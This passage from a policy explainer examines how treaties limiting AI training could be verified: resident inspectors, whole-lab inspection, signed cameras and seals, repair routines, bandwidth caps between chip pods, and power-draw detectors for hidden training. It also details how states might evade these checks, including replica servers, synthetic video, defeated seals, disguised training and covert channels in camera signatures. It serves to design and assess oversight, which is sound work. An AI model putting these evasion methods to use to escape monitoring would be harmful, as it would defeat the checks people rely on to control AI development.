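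Managed access also needs changing, because letting a host cover its computers and log them off would hide what the inspectors came to examine. At a data centre, the operator could instead cover screens, customers' names and the labels on network cables, and take out storage drives. It would have to leave the chips' identifiers visible, switch on each sampled server, disconnect it from outside networks and run the inspectors' calculation on it. Operators would be wary of running a rival state's software, and could reasonably ask to read the test program in advance. The INF protocol similarly let the host examine inspectors' equipment on arrival and impound anything unrelated to the inspection.

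Hosts may keep some racks covered, for example because they hold encryption equipment. Under the INF Treaty, hosts could show that a covered object was not a missile by partly uncovering, measuring or weighing it. Measuring would help little in a data centre, because a rack of storage drives can be the same size as a rack of AI servers. A power reading would help, but it would miss a switched-off server. In doubtful cases, the host would have to lift enough of the cover to show the circuit boards.

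The defence ministry might accept a narrower inspection, in which the team picks 30 of the hall's 1,250 servers by position number. Ministry staff would stop the jobs on those servers and remove the drives, and a single inspector would watch the tests. If a tenth of the hall's servers were missing or fake, the inspection would find at least one of them about 96% of the time. If only 1% were missing or fake, the chance would be 26%.

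None of this shows what the ministry does with the chips after the inspector leaves. If it allowed no other check, its 10,000 H100s could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days without a single chip being moved. Scher and colleagues would accept less physical access at sensitive sites and compensate with more automated monitoring, though they acknowledge that other parties might find this unfair. Capping the number of lightly inspected chips would limit the danger. But to keep those chips from reaching a 10^24 FLOP limit within 100 days, the cap would have to be below 290 H100s, and armed forces would probably want many more.

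### Inspectors who stay inside

The same draft agreement would keep inspectors on site permanently. To make this practical, each state would first have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger building and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Inspectors should be able to reach each site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. If there were too many sites to monitor, the agreement's technical body could order a state to use fewer.

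Scher and colleagues also consider doing this in stages. Monitoring would begin in the first ten days at sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and in the next thirty at those with more than 10,000. This would allow time to add inspectors but also give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

At the declared sites, states would accept "continuous on-site verification". The methods could include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of jobs the operator has declared. If the technical body could not rule out forbidden use, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors could check that they stayed off. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could refuse or demand changes. The state would have to report all the code and data for the run, but the inspectors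 could not take data or storage devices away.

Keeping two inspectors on duty at a site at all hours takes 336 working hours a week, or between eight and nine people on 40-hour weeks. A hundred sites would need about 840 inspectors, three times as many as the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without government inspectors present. These examples show that industry can operate under permanent inspection, but those inspectors work for the plant's own government, while some inspectors under an AI agreement would work for that government's main rival. *Article VII*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the draft text, assigns inspection to an international agency, which a host might accept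 more easily.

Bringing the chips together also creates a military risk. Scher and colleagues favor concentrating chips because this makes them easier to watch and, if a state breaks the agreement, easier to disable. But the inspected state may see this as giving its enemy a list of targets, which could make it more reluctant to declare everything.

### Reading a laboratory's logs and messages

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", which would cover more than hardware. American and Chinese inspectors would work beside employees at each other's leading AI companies and question them about their work. They could also read, but not alter, the companies' messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. AI systems could search this material for signs of a violation and pass any they find to a person.

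The two kinds of access differ in what they reveal about compliance, and also in what they give away:

| What inspectors examine | What it shows about compliance | What else a rival learns |
|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers and rack positions | Whether registered chips are present | How many chips each owner has, and where |
| Power and network readings | Whether large jobs may be running | How busy the site is, and when it breaks down |
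| Job logs | The size and date of each recorded run | The pace of the company's research |
| Code and training data | Whether a run uses forbidden methods | Methods the company has kept from competitors |
| Staff messages | Work that employees kept out of the logs | Plans, security weaknesses and private matters |

Whole-lab inspection could therefore support rules that counting chips cannot, such as limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. AI Frontiers argues that it would also be easy to set up, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save their experiment logs. But a company's logs cover only work on its own systems. A state could run its forbidden project in another building with other staff, so inspectors inside the known laboratories would still need the registry. AI Frontiers relies on chip suppliers' sales records, satellite images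 and electricity data to find such a project.

AI Frontiers compares its plan with START, under which American and Russian inspectors entered each other's bases and counted warheads by hand. Those visits show that rivals can admit each other's inspectors, but they were much narrower than what the plan proposes. START inspectors could not take photographs or speak freely to soldiers, let alone read the base commander's messages.

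The proposal's main answer to worries about secrecy is that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. Employees change jobs, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal message boards. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce insiders, attack networking software or plant spyware in hardware before delivery. If theft is that easy, inspectors would learn little that a determined government couldn't already get.

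This has some indirect support. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so American secrecy cannot be holding it back very far. But Chinese companies also learn from published papers and make their own discoveries, so the short gap does not show how much they steal, and AI Frontiers gives no figure for the theft.

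Another weakness of the argument is that a thief may need only one copy of one good idea, while an inspector trying to rule out a hidden training run has to see nearly everything. Whole-lab inspection would therefore expose a great deal that thieves would have missed, and on the same day employees wrote it. The argument is most convincing for ideas that hundreds of employees already know, and weaker for the company's own security arrangements, its customers' data and any military work. An inspector's account that can read every file would also be an attractive target for thieves from other countries.

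The leading side would also lose more, because the other side has more to learn from it. While an agreement lasts, stolen methods may be of limited use because neither side can use them to train a larger model. If the agreement collapsed, the side that had been behind would keep what it had learned.

AI companies have offered a milder form of this access. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. It is unclear how far either company has carried this out. Convincing evidence that they have would include the evaluators' names, a list of the systems they can read, and confirmation that they can publish findings without the company's approval.

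Even if the companies keep these pledges in full, voluntary access is weaker than treaty inspection, because a company can send away the evaluators it invited. Voluntary access would still be a useful trial of inspection. For example, a company could plant records of a fictional forbidden training run in its logs and measure how long the evaluators took to find them.

### Three inspections or seven

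In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying the ban would require on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, according to a War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI. The two sides also disagreed on other issues, including inspection procedures. The talks on a full ban failed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

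Suppose, for illustration, that instruments record 20 doubtful tremors a year and one of them is a secret test. Three random inspections would find it 15% of the time, and seven would find it 35% of the time. The explosion would be over before inspectors arrived, so the violator would keep what it learned even if caught. To deter the test, the loss from exposure must be about 6.7 times the gain with three inspections, or 2.9 times with seven. Neither government could determine from seismology which number of inspections was enough. War on the Rocks describes three and seven as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, made by governments that knew each inspection was also an opportunity to spy.

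According to the article, which draws on political science research, the same conflict is likely over AI. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge compliance can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the conflict depends on the technology. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian industry. A fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain many unrelated commercial secrets. Data centres fall between the two because they are large and visible from outside but mix commercial, scientific and military work inside.

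War on the Rocks then argues that AI makes the conflict worse over time. Better software for analysing inspection data would detect more violations, but it would also extract more secrets. Even total chip use, reported over time, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the figures and analyse them again years later with better tools. If a state responded by releasing less data, it would leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access.

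This prediction is reasoned but untested. Matching a chip's identifier to the registry reveals very little, however good the analysis software is. Power readings taken every second for a year, or a laboratory's complete logs, could reveal much more. The cycle is therefore more serious for checks on how chips are used than for checks on where they are.

A War on the Rocks article recommends making inspections "filterable", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected side can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The size rule at the Votkinsk gate and the limited sample analysis in the Chemical Weapons Convention come close to this. Whether anyone can achieve it for AI chips against a determined state remains "conjecture", according to the article.

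The draft by Scher and colleagues takes almost the opposite approach. Challenge inspectors are supposed to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The body may also ask for copies of models from monitored training runs, including the finished model. Read literally, these provisions would let each of the two governments obtain any model trained in the other's country with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could avoid this by testing each model at the site where its owner trained it and sending the two governments only the results.

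## What can cameras and seals establish between visits?

A chip count starts to go out of date as soon as the inspectors leave. Cameras and seals keep it useful for longer by recording whether anyone has moved or opened what the inspectors counted. If that record is complete, the next team can accept the old count for everything that stayed in view or under seal, and spend its time on whatever changed. Nuclear inspectors call this continuity of knowledge.

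The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used cameras and seals for decades, and its figures for 2023 list 1,376 surveillance cameras and 26,000 verified seals. The agency needs them because its inspectors are usually away from any given site. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it carried out over 3,150 field checks at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations. That averages about one check per location every five months, which is long enough for a violator to finish a 100-day training run.

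### Inside a safeguards camera

The IAEA's cameras sit in tamper-indicating containers and can run on batteries for long periods, according to an IAEA description. Opening the container should leave visible damage. A stronger design also erases the camera's secret key when opened, so the camera could no longer sign its pictures even if someone repaired the damage perfectly.

A signing camera combines each image with the time and a running number, then signs the result with its key. If somebody later changes a pixel, the signature no longer matches, and deleting an image leaves a gap in the numbering. Avellar and Grunewald would also require an identity certificate, a credential in the camera's hardware that ties the footage to one device. They note that IAEA-grade cameras are not sold commercially. The best ordinary model they found has secure hardware and certificates, but they could not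 confirm that it embeds the time or place in its images.

A signature does not prove that the camera's clock is right. To check when images were made, inspectors can regularly send the camera a new random number, which it must include in its next images. Those images cannot be older than the number. If the camera then sends out a fingerprint of the images within ten minutes, they cannot have been made after that.

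A signed status report can include the fingerprint, the battery level and whether the container is closed. These reports matter most when the images stay on site, because without the reports inspectors would not discover that a camera had stopped working until their next visit.

The IAEA receives some images over a network and reviews others at the facility. Transmission is quicker, but few data centre owners would want a rival government to watch their halls live. A compromise would be to send only the status reports and keep the images in a box that both sides have sealed. Inspectors could then ask for the images from a particular hour and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on monitoring AI data centres, applies the same principle to network records.

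### Passive and electronic seals

A seal holds a door or box shut and should reveal any opening. A typical passive seal is a wire loop ending in a small body with unique marks, which inspectors record beforehand and check again later. An electronic seal sends light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time of every interruption. Passive seals are cheaper, but electronic ones suit places that staff have to open for legitimate work, because inspectors can compare each opening with the operator's repair log.

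The IAEA is replacing both kinds of seal. According to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), inspectors can check the new passive seal on the spot, so fewer seals have to go back to headquarters. The new electronic seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and the agency had finished designing a wireless version. Wireless seals would save a lot of cabling in a hall with hundreds of racks, but a host worried about hidden transmitters might insist on cables.

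Cameras and seals work best together because seals do not show who opened a door and cameras do not show what is inside a closed box. They also fail in different ways. The IAEA recently approved a dual system of cameras and seals for a dry storage facility in Brazil.

*Vulnerability Assessment of Security Seals* (1997), by Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports the best-known tests of how far a seal can be trusted on its own. They studied 94 passive and electronic seals, both commercial and government designs, many used for critical purposes. They counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and then reseal or replace it without detection. The team defeated all 94 with quick, cheap, low-tech methods, and found that a seal's price was a poor guide to its security.

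The tests do not give a failure rate for the newer seals the IAEA uses now. The testers could also study and practise on each type beforehand, but a state would do the same. Johnston and Garcia thought that small changes to many of the seals, or to how people used and inspected them, would improve them greatly. Johnston also proposed a seal containing a secret number that is destroyed when the seal is opened. A violator who may be able to hide a scratch still could not restore the number without knowing it. The key-erasing camera container works the same way.

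### Covering one data hall

Take one hall of the site in the earlier examples, with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. At five servers to a rack, it has 250 racks, which might stand in ten rows of 25 with 11 aisles between and beside them. The following layout is invented, but it gives an idea of the numbers:

| Place | Cameras | Seals and other sensors | What the record should reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
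| Rack aisles | 22, one at each end of every aisle | An electronic seal on each rack | A server leaving its position, or a new one arriving |
| Staff door | 2, inside and outside | Metal detector | Equipment in bags or on trolleys |
| Two fire exits | 2 | An electronic seal on each door | Any opening |
| Loading bay | 4 | Scanner for crates | Chips in deliveries or waste |
| Spare-parts store and repair bench | 2 | Sealed cabinets, laser curtain | Spares leaving without a repair to explain them |
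| Cable entry room | 2 | Seals on ducts and cabinets | New links to chips elsewhere |
| Recorder room | 2 | Box sealed by both sides | Interference with the stored images |

The list includes the cable room because an operator could break the rules without removing a chip from its rack, by connecting the hall to a second cluster for one large run. The cameras at the two ends of each aisle face each other, which meets Avellar and Grunewald's recommendation that every camera be in view of at least one other. Anyone who covered one lens would appear in the other camera's images.

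A laser curtain combines video cameras with laser scanners, which raise an alarm when anything crosses a boundary around stored items. By the end of 2024 the IAEA had installed them at five facilities in four states, as an alternative to sealing every cask of nuclear material separately. In a data centre, they would suit the spare-parts store or a hall whose chips had been switched off under the treaty. They would be impractical in a working aisle, because technicians would constantly trigger the alarm.

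The layout needs 36 cameras. A site with ten such halls would need about 360, more than a quarter of the IAEA's total, and a hundred such sites would need 26 times as many cameras as the IAEA has. Price is unlikely to be the obstacle. The IAEA's 55,600 registered items of equipment cost over €259 million, an average of about €4,700 each, though they include everything from laboratory machines to software. Even at ten times that average, 36 cameras would cost about €1.7 million, while the hall's chips are worth around $500 million. *A system overview* sets a target of keeping the cost of monitoring below 10% of the hardware's cost, and ideally below 1%.

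Reviewing the images is a larger task. If each camera takes a picture every ten seconds, the hall's cameras produce about 311,000 images a day, or 28 million in 90 days. The IAEA has authorised image-recognition software for this work at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. If such software flagged one image in a thousand and an inspector spent five seconds on each, reviewing 90 days of flagged images from one hall would take about 39 hours. Inspectors should also check a random sample of the images the software did not flag, because a missed removal matters much more than a false alarm.

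### When a chip fails

At the replacement rate used earlier, this hall would replace about 45 chips a year, or nearly one a week. The aisle cameras cannot see inside the servers, so the repair has to happen somewhere a camera can film it closely. One routine would be:

1. The operator reports the fault, the server's position and the chip's identifier before anyone opens the rack.
2. A technician opens the rack, whose seal records the time, and takes the server to the repair bench without leaving the cameras' view.
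3. At the bench, the technician shows the camera the identifiers of the failed chip and of a spare from the sealed cabinet, and then swaps them.
4. The failed chip goes into a sealed box, because it may still work. It stays there until inspectors collect it or watch its destruction.
5. The technician returns the server to its rack and closes the seal. The new chip answers an attestation challenge, and the operator updates the registry.

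The inspecting party then compares the times recorded by the seal, the images and the registry entry. If they match, nobody needs to make a special trip. On the next visit, inspectors should check the box and some of the replaced chips in person, since a technician could show the camera one chip and install another.

### When a camera fails

Suppose an aisle camera stops sending status reports at two in the morning. The operator should report the failure within an hour, leave the camera alone and not move any equipment in that aisle. The inspecting party checks the images from the facing camera and the times on the rack seals. If these cover the whole outage, the record has no real gap, and the inspectorate only has to send somebody with a replacement. Both sides should be present when that person opens the broken camera, because the inspectors will want to check it for tampering and the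 host will want to check it for hidden electronics.

If both of an aisle's cameras fail and the seals are also in doubt, inspectors have to recount the servers, but only in that aisle. An aisle with racks on both sides gives access to 250 servers. If a violator took the 37 servers needed for a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP from this aisle, inspectors checking 19 random positions there would have a 95% chance of finding at least one server missing. If the same failures had affected the whole hall, they would need to check about 100 positions. Short outages may not require a recount, because removing a heavy server might take two people ten minutes, so removing 37 would take them about six hours.

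Most failures will be innocent. IAEA equipment of this kind, including electronic seals, was over 99.9% available in the year to June 2025. That figure compares failures with the number of times the systems were in use, so it does not show how long each gap lasted. If each camera failed once in ten years, the ten-hall site would still have 36 failures a year. *A system overview* warns that false alarms could end an agreement if the inspecting side treats every fault as cheating, and that a cheat could pass off tampering as a fault if the inspecting side excuses them all. The draft recommends testing the equipment for typical faults beforehand and agreeing on how to investigate a failure and determine whether it was an error or intentional.

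Replacing damaged cameras can take months if the parties have to bargain over it, as happened in Iran. In summer 2021 a sabotage attack destroyed IAEA cameras at Karaj, a workshop that made parts for uranium centrifuges. Iran agreed to replacements only in December, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran will permit IAEA to replace damaged cameras at nuclear site* (2021). An Iranian outlet quoted by The Jerusalem Post said that Iran had first completed "judicial and security checks" on the affected cameras. A host may have good reason to examine foreign equipment after an attack, but a treaty should require a replacement camera within a few days and let the host continue examining the old one afterwards.

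### Keeping screens out of view

The cameras only have to show whether equipment has moved, so their resolution can be low. At one centimetre per pixel, the front of an eight-chip server is about 48 pixels wide and 36 high, which is enough to see somebody pull it out. Letters on a screen are smaller than one pixel, too small to read. But objects close to the lens appear in more detail, so operators would have to keep desks and screens away from the cameras, or the two sides could agree on a metal mask that blocks part of the view. A physical mask is better than software blurring because the host can see that it is there.

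Racks can carry position numbers instead of customers' names. The repair bench is more sensitive because its camera has to read identifiers. Technicians should remove a server's storage drives before bringing it to the bench, and keep nothing but the server on the bench. The host could also check test images from every camera before the system starts, and again whenever someone moves a camera.

Sensors that do not produce ordinary pictures might expose even less. The scanners in a laser curtain record shapes and movement, not text. The IAEA has listed non-optical sensing among its priorities for future cameras.

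### What an intact record proves

If inspectors return after five months and find no gaps in the images and no unexplained openings, the servers they counted are probably still there, provided that the equipment worked as intended, its keys stayed secret and the reviewers missed nothing. If the inspectors counted replicas, the record shows only that the replicas have not moved. The record also contains almost no evidence about what the chips were calculating.

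Monitoring one building also does not cover others. Avellar and Grunewald recount that in the 1990s a United Nations commission in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at stands for testing missile engines, to confirm that no prohibited activity took place there. Those cameras could not film a test anywhere else. The IAEA had earlier failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, partly because it relied on inspecting particular facilities.

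A broken monitoring record proves even less, because a gap supports neither guilt nor innocence. American and Israeli strikes hit Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors could not get into the damaged facilities afterwards. *UN says IAEA lost oversight of Iran's nuclear programme after US-Israeli strikes* (The National, 2026) reports that a UN official told the Security Council in July 2026 that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge at all of Iran's declared facilities. The IAEA could no longer verify how many centrifuges Iran had or was making. Its June report (IAEA, 2026) records that it had warned Iran in January that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that there had been no diversion. The report does not claim that there had been any. Russia's representative replied in the Council that the agency had never verified a diversion to military purposes,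 which is consistent with the IAEA's warning. *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (Egypt Independent, 2026) reports that by September the IAEA was asking the UN to hold Iran accountable.

In Ukraine, monitoring equipment kept working where the war restricted inspectors' access. The IAEA says remote data collection, unattended sensors and seals were vital to maintaining continuity of knowledge there. So cameras can compensate for missing inspectors for a while, as long as the host leaves them running.

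After a gap in monitoring at a data centre, inspectors can recount the chips, but the recount shows only that the chips are there now. If a state had removed 290 H100s, used them for 100 days to train a forbidden model and then returned them, every chip would still match the registry.

### Synthetic video and staged scenes

Avellar and Grunewald regard synthetic video as a significant threat, since software can now generate false footage quickly enough to replace a live feed. Signing images blocks the simplest attack, swapping the pictures after they leave the camera. It does not help if the scene itself is false, because the camera will put a valid signature on a picture of a screen or a rack of replicas.

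Unpredictable tests make footage harder to fake. The inspecting party could ask staff to hold up a code, as in the video walkthroughs described earlier. It could also install small lamps that flash at random times, so that a forger would have to get the changing light and shadows right in every overlapping view. These tests will probably become weaker as video generation improves, and they do not work against physical replicas, which cast real shadows.

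Independent sensors can expose a false video even if it looks realistic. To pass off footage of a quiet aisle while servers are leaving, an attacker must also falsify the records from the rack seals, the laser curtain and the loading bay scanner so that they match the video. Avellar and Grunewald expect such an attack to be harder and more likely to fail. *A system overview* warns that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the whole system and use only the methods that work reliably. Even then, the attacker has to get past every layer each time.

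Surprise visits are the best defense against replicas, because inspectors can switch the servers on. The IAEA averages about 2.3 field checks per location a year. If visits came at random at that rate, a replica kept in place for 100 days would have a 47% chance of being visited. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 11 visits a year. Each visit would also have to include physical tests, because the replica would match the camera's pictures perfectly.

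### Fixed cameras or a live walkthrough?

Avellar and Grunewald rate both fixed cameras and walkthroughs "medium", but their strengths differ. Fixed cameras record continuously and are intrusive mainly during installation. In a walkthrough, an auditor can direct staff to open a server and read a chip's number, which is not possible with a fixed camera, but the auditor learns nothing about the day before or after.

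Walkthroughs therefore cannot provide continuity of knowledge. They are more useful for following up a doubtful image or an unexplained seal opening, and for sites too small to justify permanent equipment. They also take staff time. Opening 300 servers at three minutes each would take 15 hours, so the auditor would need several crews or several days. The auditor should control the encrypted video link, because otherwise the inspected company would control both the scene and the feed.

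### Whose electronics?

The inspecting party would prefer to supply the cameras itself, because a camera built by the host might sign false pictures. The host worries that a foreign camera could contain a hidden microphone or radio, and that its owner, who knows the signing key, could forge pictures of a violation that never happened.

As a partial solution, the inspecting party could deliver 72 identical cameras, and the host could pick 36 at random to install and take the other 36 apart. If five of the 72 contained hidden electronics, the host would have a 97% chance of taking apart at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 50%. This only helps if the host can recognise the alteration, which is doubtful for changes inside a chip. *A system overview* assumes that neither side should ever trust an information-processing chip that it did not make itself, even after inspection.

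On that assumption, each side needs its own device. Each party could build a camera, and the two could sit side by side behind the same window with matching views. The inspecting party would rely on its own camera to detect a violation, and the host could use the other to disprove a forged accusation. This doubles the number of cameras, which is affordable at the prices above. The draft similarly recommends network monitors from separate supply chains, whose results the parties would cross-check.

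The host also needs to control what leaves the building. It could require the cameras to sign their status reports but leave them unencrypted, so that it can read each report before passing it on through a one-way link. A rigged camera could still hide information in the random-looking digits of its signatures, up to about 32 bytes per signature with a common signature type. If each sent a report every ten minutes, 36 cameras could leak at most about 170 kilobytes a day this way. At that rate, copying a two-terabyte model would take more than 30,000 years, but a password would fit in a single signature. *A system overview* proposes that some sensors, such as those that listen for suspicious radio signals, be allowed to send nothing except an alarm.

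The IAEA already shares some equipment with the states it inspects. National and regional authorities have supplied cameras for joint use and helped develop the software used to review the data. Rival powers would probably be less willing to rely on each other's equipment and software than the IAEA and those authorities are.

None of these arrangements would make it safe to leave a device alone with a capable state indefinitely. *A system overview* considers it unlikely that tamper-evident technology will provide full assurance against such a state in the near future, if ever. It therefore assumes that other cameras and sensors, or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds, will watch the monitoring equipment for as long as it is in use, and that inspectors will examine randomly chosen pieces of it.

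## Can inspectors tell what the chips are being used for?

A camera can show that a chip stayed in its rack, but not whether it was training a forbidden model or answering permitted users' questions. The 10,000-H100 hall from the previous section could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 29 days without anyone moving a chip.

Inspecting the whole lab would address this question, but several other checks expose much less of the operator's work. The simplest applies to chips that nobody is using.

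### Chips that are switched off

Chips cannot train anything without power, so one option is to shut them down. Inspectors could lock the circuit breakers, unplug the network cables, seal the racks and meter every power cable entering the hall. Scher and Thiergart mention this option for emergencies and transitions, but they do not want to rely on it because it would also stop valuable permitted work.

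Almost nothing else in the hall draws power, so the 0.4 megawatts drawn by 290 extra chips would be obvious, though it could go unnoticed at a large working site. Running them for 100 days would take about 900 megawatt-hours, far more than batteries hidden in the racks could hold, so the operator would have to bring in a generator or an unmetered cable. Cameras and inspectors could look for both.

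A government could still cut the seals and turn everything back on. The meters would show this immediately, and the hall would then need about four weeks to finish a 10^25 FLOP run, so other governments would have some time to respond.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Most operators will want to keep their chips running. They could still make a large training run impractical by slowing the data links between groups of chips, because training sends far more data over those links than answering text queries does.

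In a large training run, each group of chips typically holds its own copy of the model and works through a different share of the data. After each step, the group calculates a gradient, which is a small correction for every weight in the model. The groups must average their gradients before the next step, or their copies will diverge. Using a finished model, which is called inference, requires no such exchange. The chips receive a question and return an answer, both of which are short pieces of text.

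Scher and Thiergart work through an example based on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. They divide the chips into pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per gradient and 6.2 seconds per step, each pod must send, and also receive:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

For inference, they start from a report that 16 chips could read about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod. Each token takes at most 17 bits:

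40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 85 kilobytes per second

The difference is a factor of about 1.5 million. Network equipment could therefore let the 128 chips in a pod communicate at full speed while restricting the pod's connection to anything outside it. Inspectors would check the cables and switch settings without needing to see any code.

New training methods make the difference much smaller. Pods can train separately for 100 steps or more before they exchange data, and they can compress the data they send. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each method could cut traffic about a hundredfold, and the two together about ten-thousandfold. The estimate is rough, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model).

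| Traffic in one direction for a 128-chip pod | Per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with rarer, compressed exchanges | 13 megabytes |
| Limit suggested in the example | 125 kilobytes |
| Reading text for inference | 85 kilobytes |

The suggested limit, 1 megabit per second, would cause about a hundredfold slowdown even in the kind of training that uses less bandwidth. Inference needs most of what the limit allows, so regulators could not lower it much if training methods improved again. They could lower it somewhat if operators compressed the text, which Scher and Thiergart expect to be easy.

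They also check another way to divide the work, in which each pod holds different layers of one very deep model and passes its intermediate results to the next pod. At the suggested limit, such a run would process about 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression made it a hundred times faster, it would still be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

At the limit of 125 kilobytes per second, loading Llama into a pod would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that fully opens the link from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours. A violator could exchange gradients while the link was open, which would take about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. But the pods would have taken almost 28,000 steps since the last exchange. In the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite, pods took at most 500 steps between exchanges, and a model with 1.1 billion weights already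 trained less well at that interval than at 125 steps.

Slow links between pods also don't prevent training inside a single pod. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 226 days without any outside link. A 10^25 FLOP run would take them more than six years. Link limits therefore suit a treaty that caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP or higher, while a treaty with a lower cap would need smaller pods or another check.

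The method could weaken further if developers used most of their training compute to generate text for models to learn from. Restricted pods could generate the text and send it over their slow links to a smaller unrestricted cluster, which would update the weights. Reinforcement learning already works partly this way, because a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the graded results. Limits this low could also block permitted services that produce images or video.

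### What a power cable reveals

Power readings interfere less with an operator's work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training peaked within about 3% of the hardware's maximum rated power, while inference left about 21% of that power unused. An operator could hide this difference by running training more slowly, so researchers have looked for patterns that are harder to disguise.

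In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. Weight updates were especially recognisable because the current dips briefly when the chip performs them.

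They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a detector trained only on the other three. Three of the disguises were caught at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed brief updates to a small set of added weights with ordinary inference, and was caught between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which a determined state might accept.

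Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of the same type of chip during permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. Scher and Thiergart had proposed using such recordings, or "signatures", in 2024. Inspectors would have temporary access to the code while they made the recording, and would need only the power readings afterwards. Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

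One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour in a hall of 10,000 chips, far too many to investigate by hand. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless they persist or recur on many chips. The rate is also unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and the test used only one chip and a model with just 168 million weights.

The method's main weakness is the reference recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training, and it raised no extra alarms that would have suggested a fault. Testing the monitor with undisguised training did not expose the problem either, because it still detected that. Inspectors would therefore have to know exactly what the chip was doing throughout the recording.

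A single power meter for a whole building would be much easier to install than 10,000 probes. Large training runs draw more power while the chips calculate and less while they exchange gradients, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this cycle even as it speeds up and slows down. The software needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

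At that rate, one meter would produce about three false alarms a day. Watching for a whole day works better. In the most effective of the eight disguises tested, the operator varies the amount of work in each step. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run, this disguise escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs. In small-scale training, it also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

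All the power data in these tests were simulated. The training run normally accounted for 90% of the AI load, and the tests that diluted it lowered its share only to 20%. A 10^24 FLOP run completed in 100 days would need 290 chips, or about 3% of this hall. Kimpson and colleagues warn that other equipment with a regular cycle, such as a power controller, can trigger the detector, and that a large enough battery between the chips and the meter could erase the rhythm.

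Inspectors could also measure heat and network traffic. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the temperature and flow of the cooling water give a second estimate of power, which would help expose an unmetered supply. But the temperature changes too slowly to show a one-second rhythm. Counting the bytes that pass between groups of chips could reveal regular exchanges of gradients without anyone reading the contents. However, loading a new model or copying a backup also produces a burst of traffic, and a violator could exchange gradients less often.

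### Why energy is a poor measure of computing

Power readings would be more useful if inspectors could convert them into FLOP. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how far an operator could exploit this conversion. The energy needed for one operation depends on the values being multiplied, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore run its declared work as cheaply as possible, let inspectors assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Ignoring the limit on available chip time, the most it can hide is:

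hidden operations = (uncertainty per declared operation × declared operations + uncertain overhead) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

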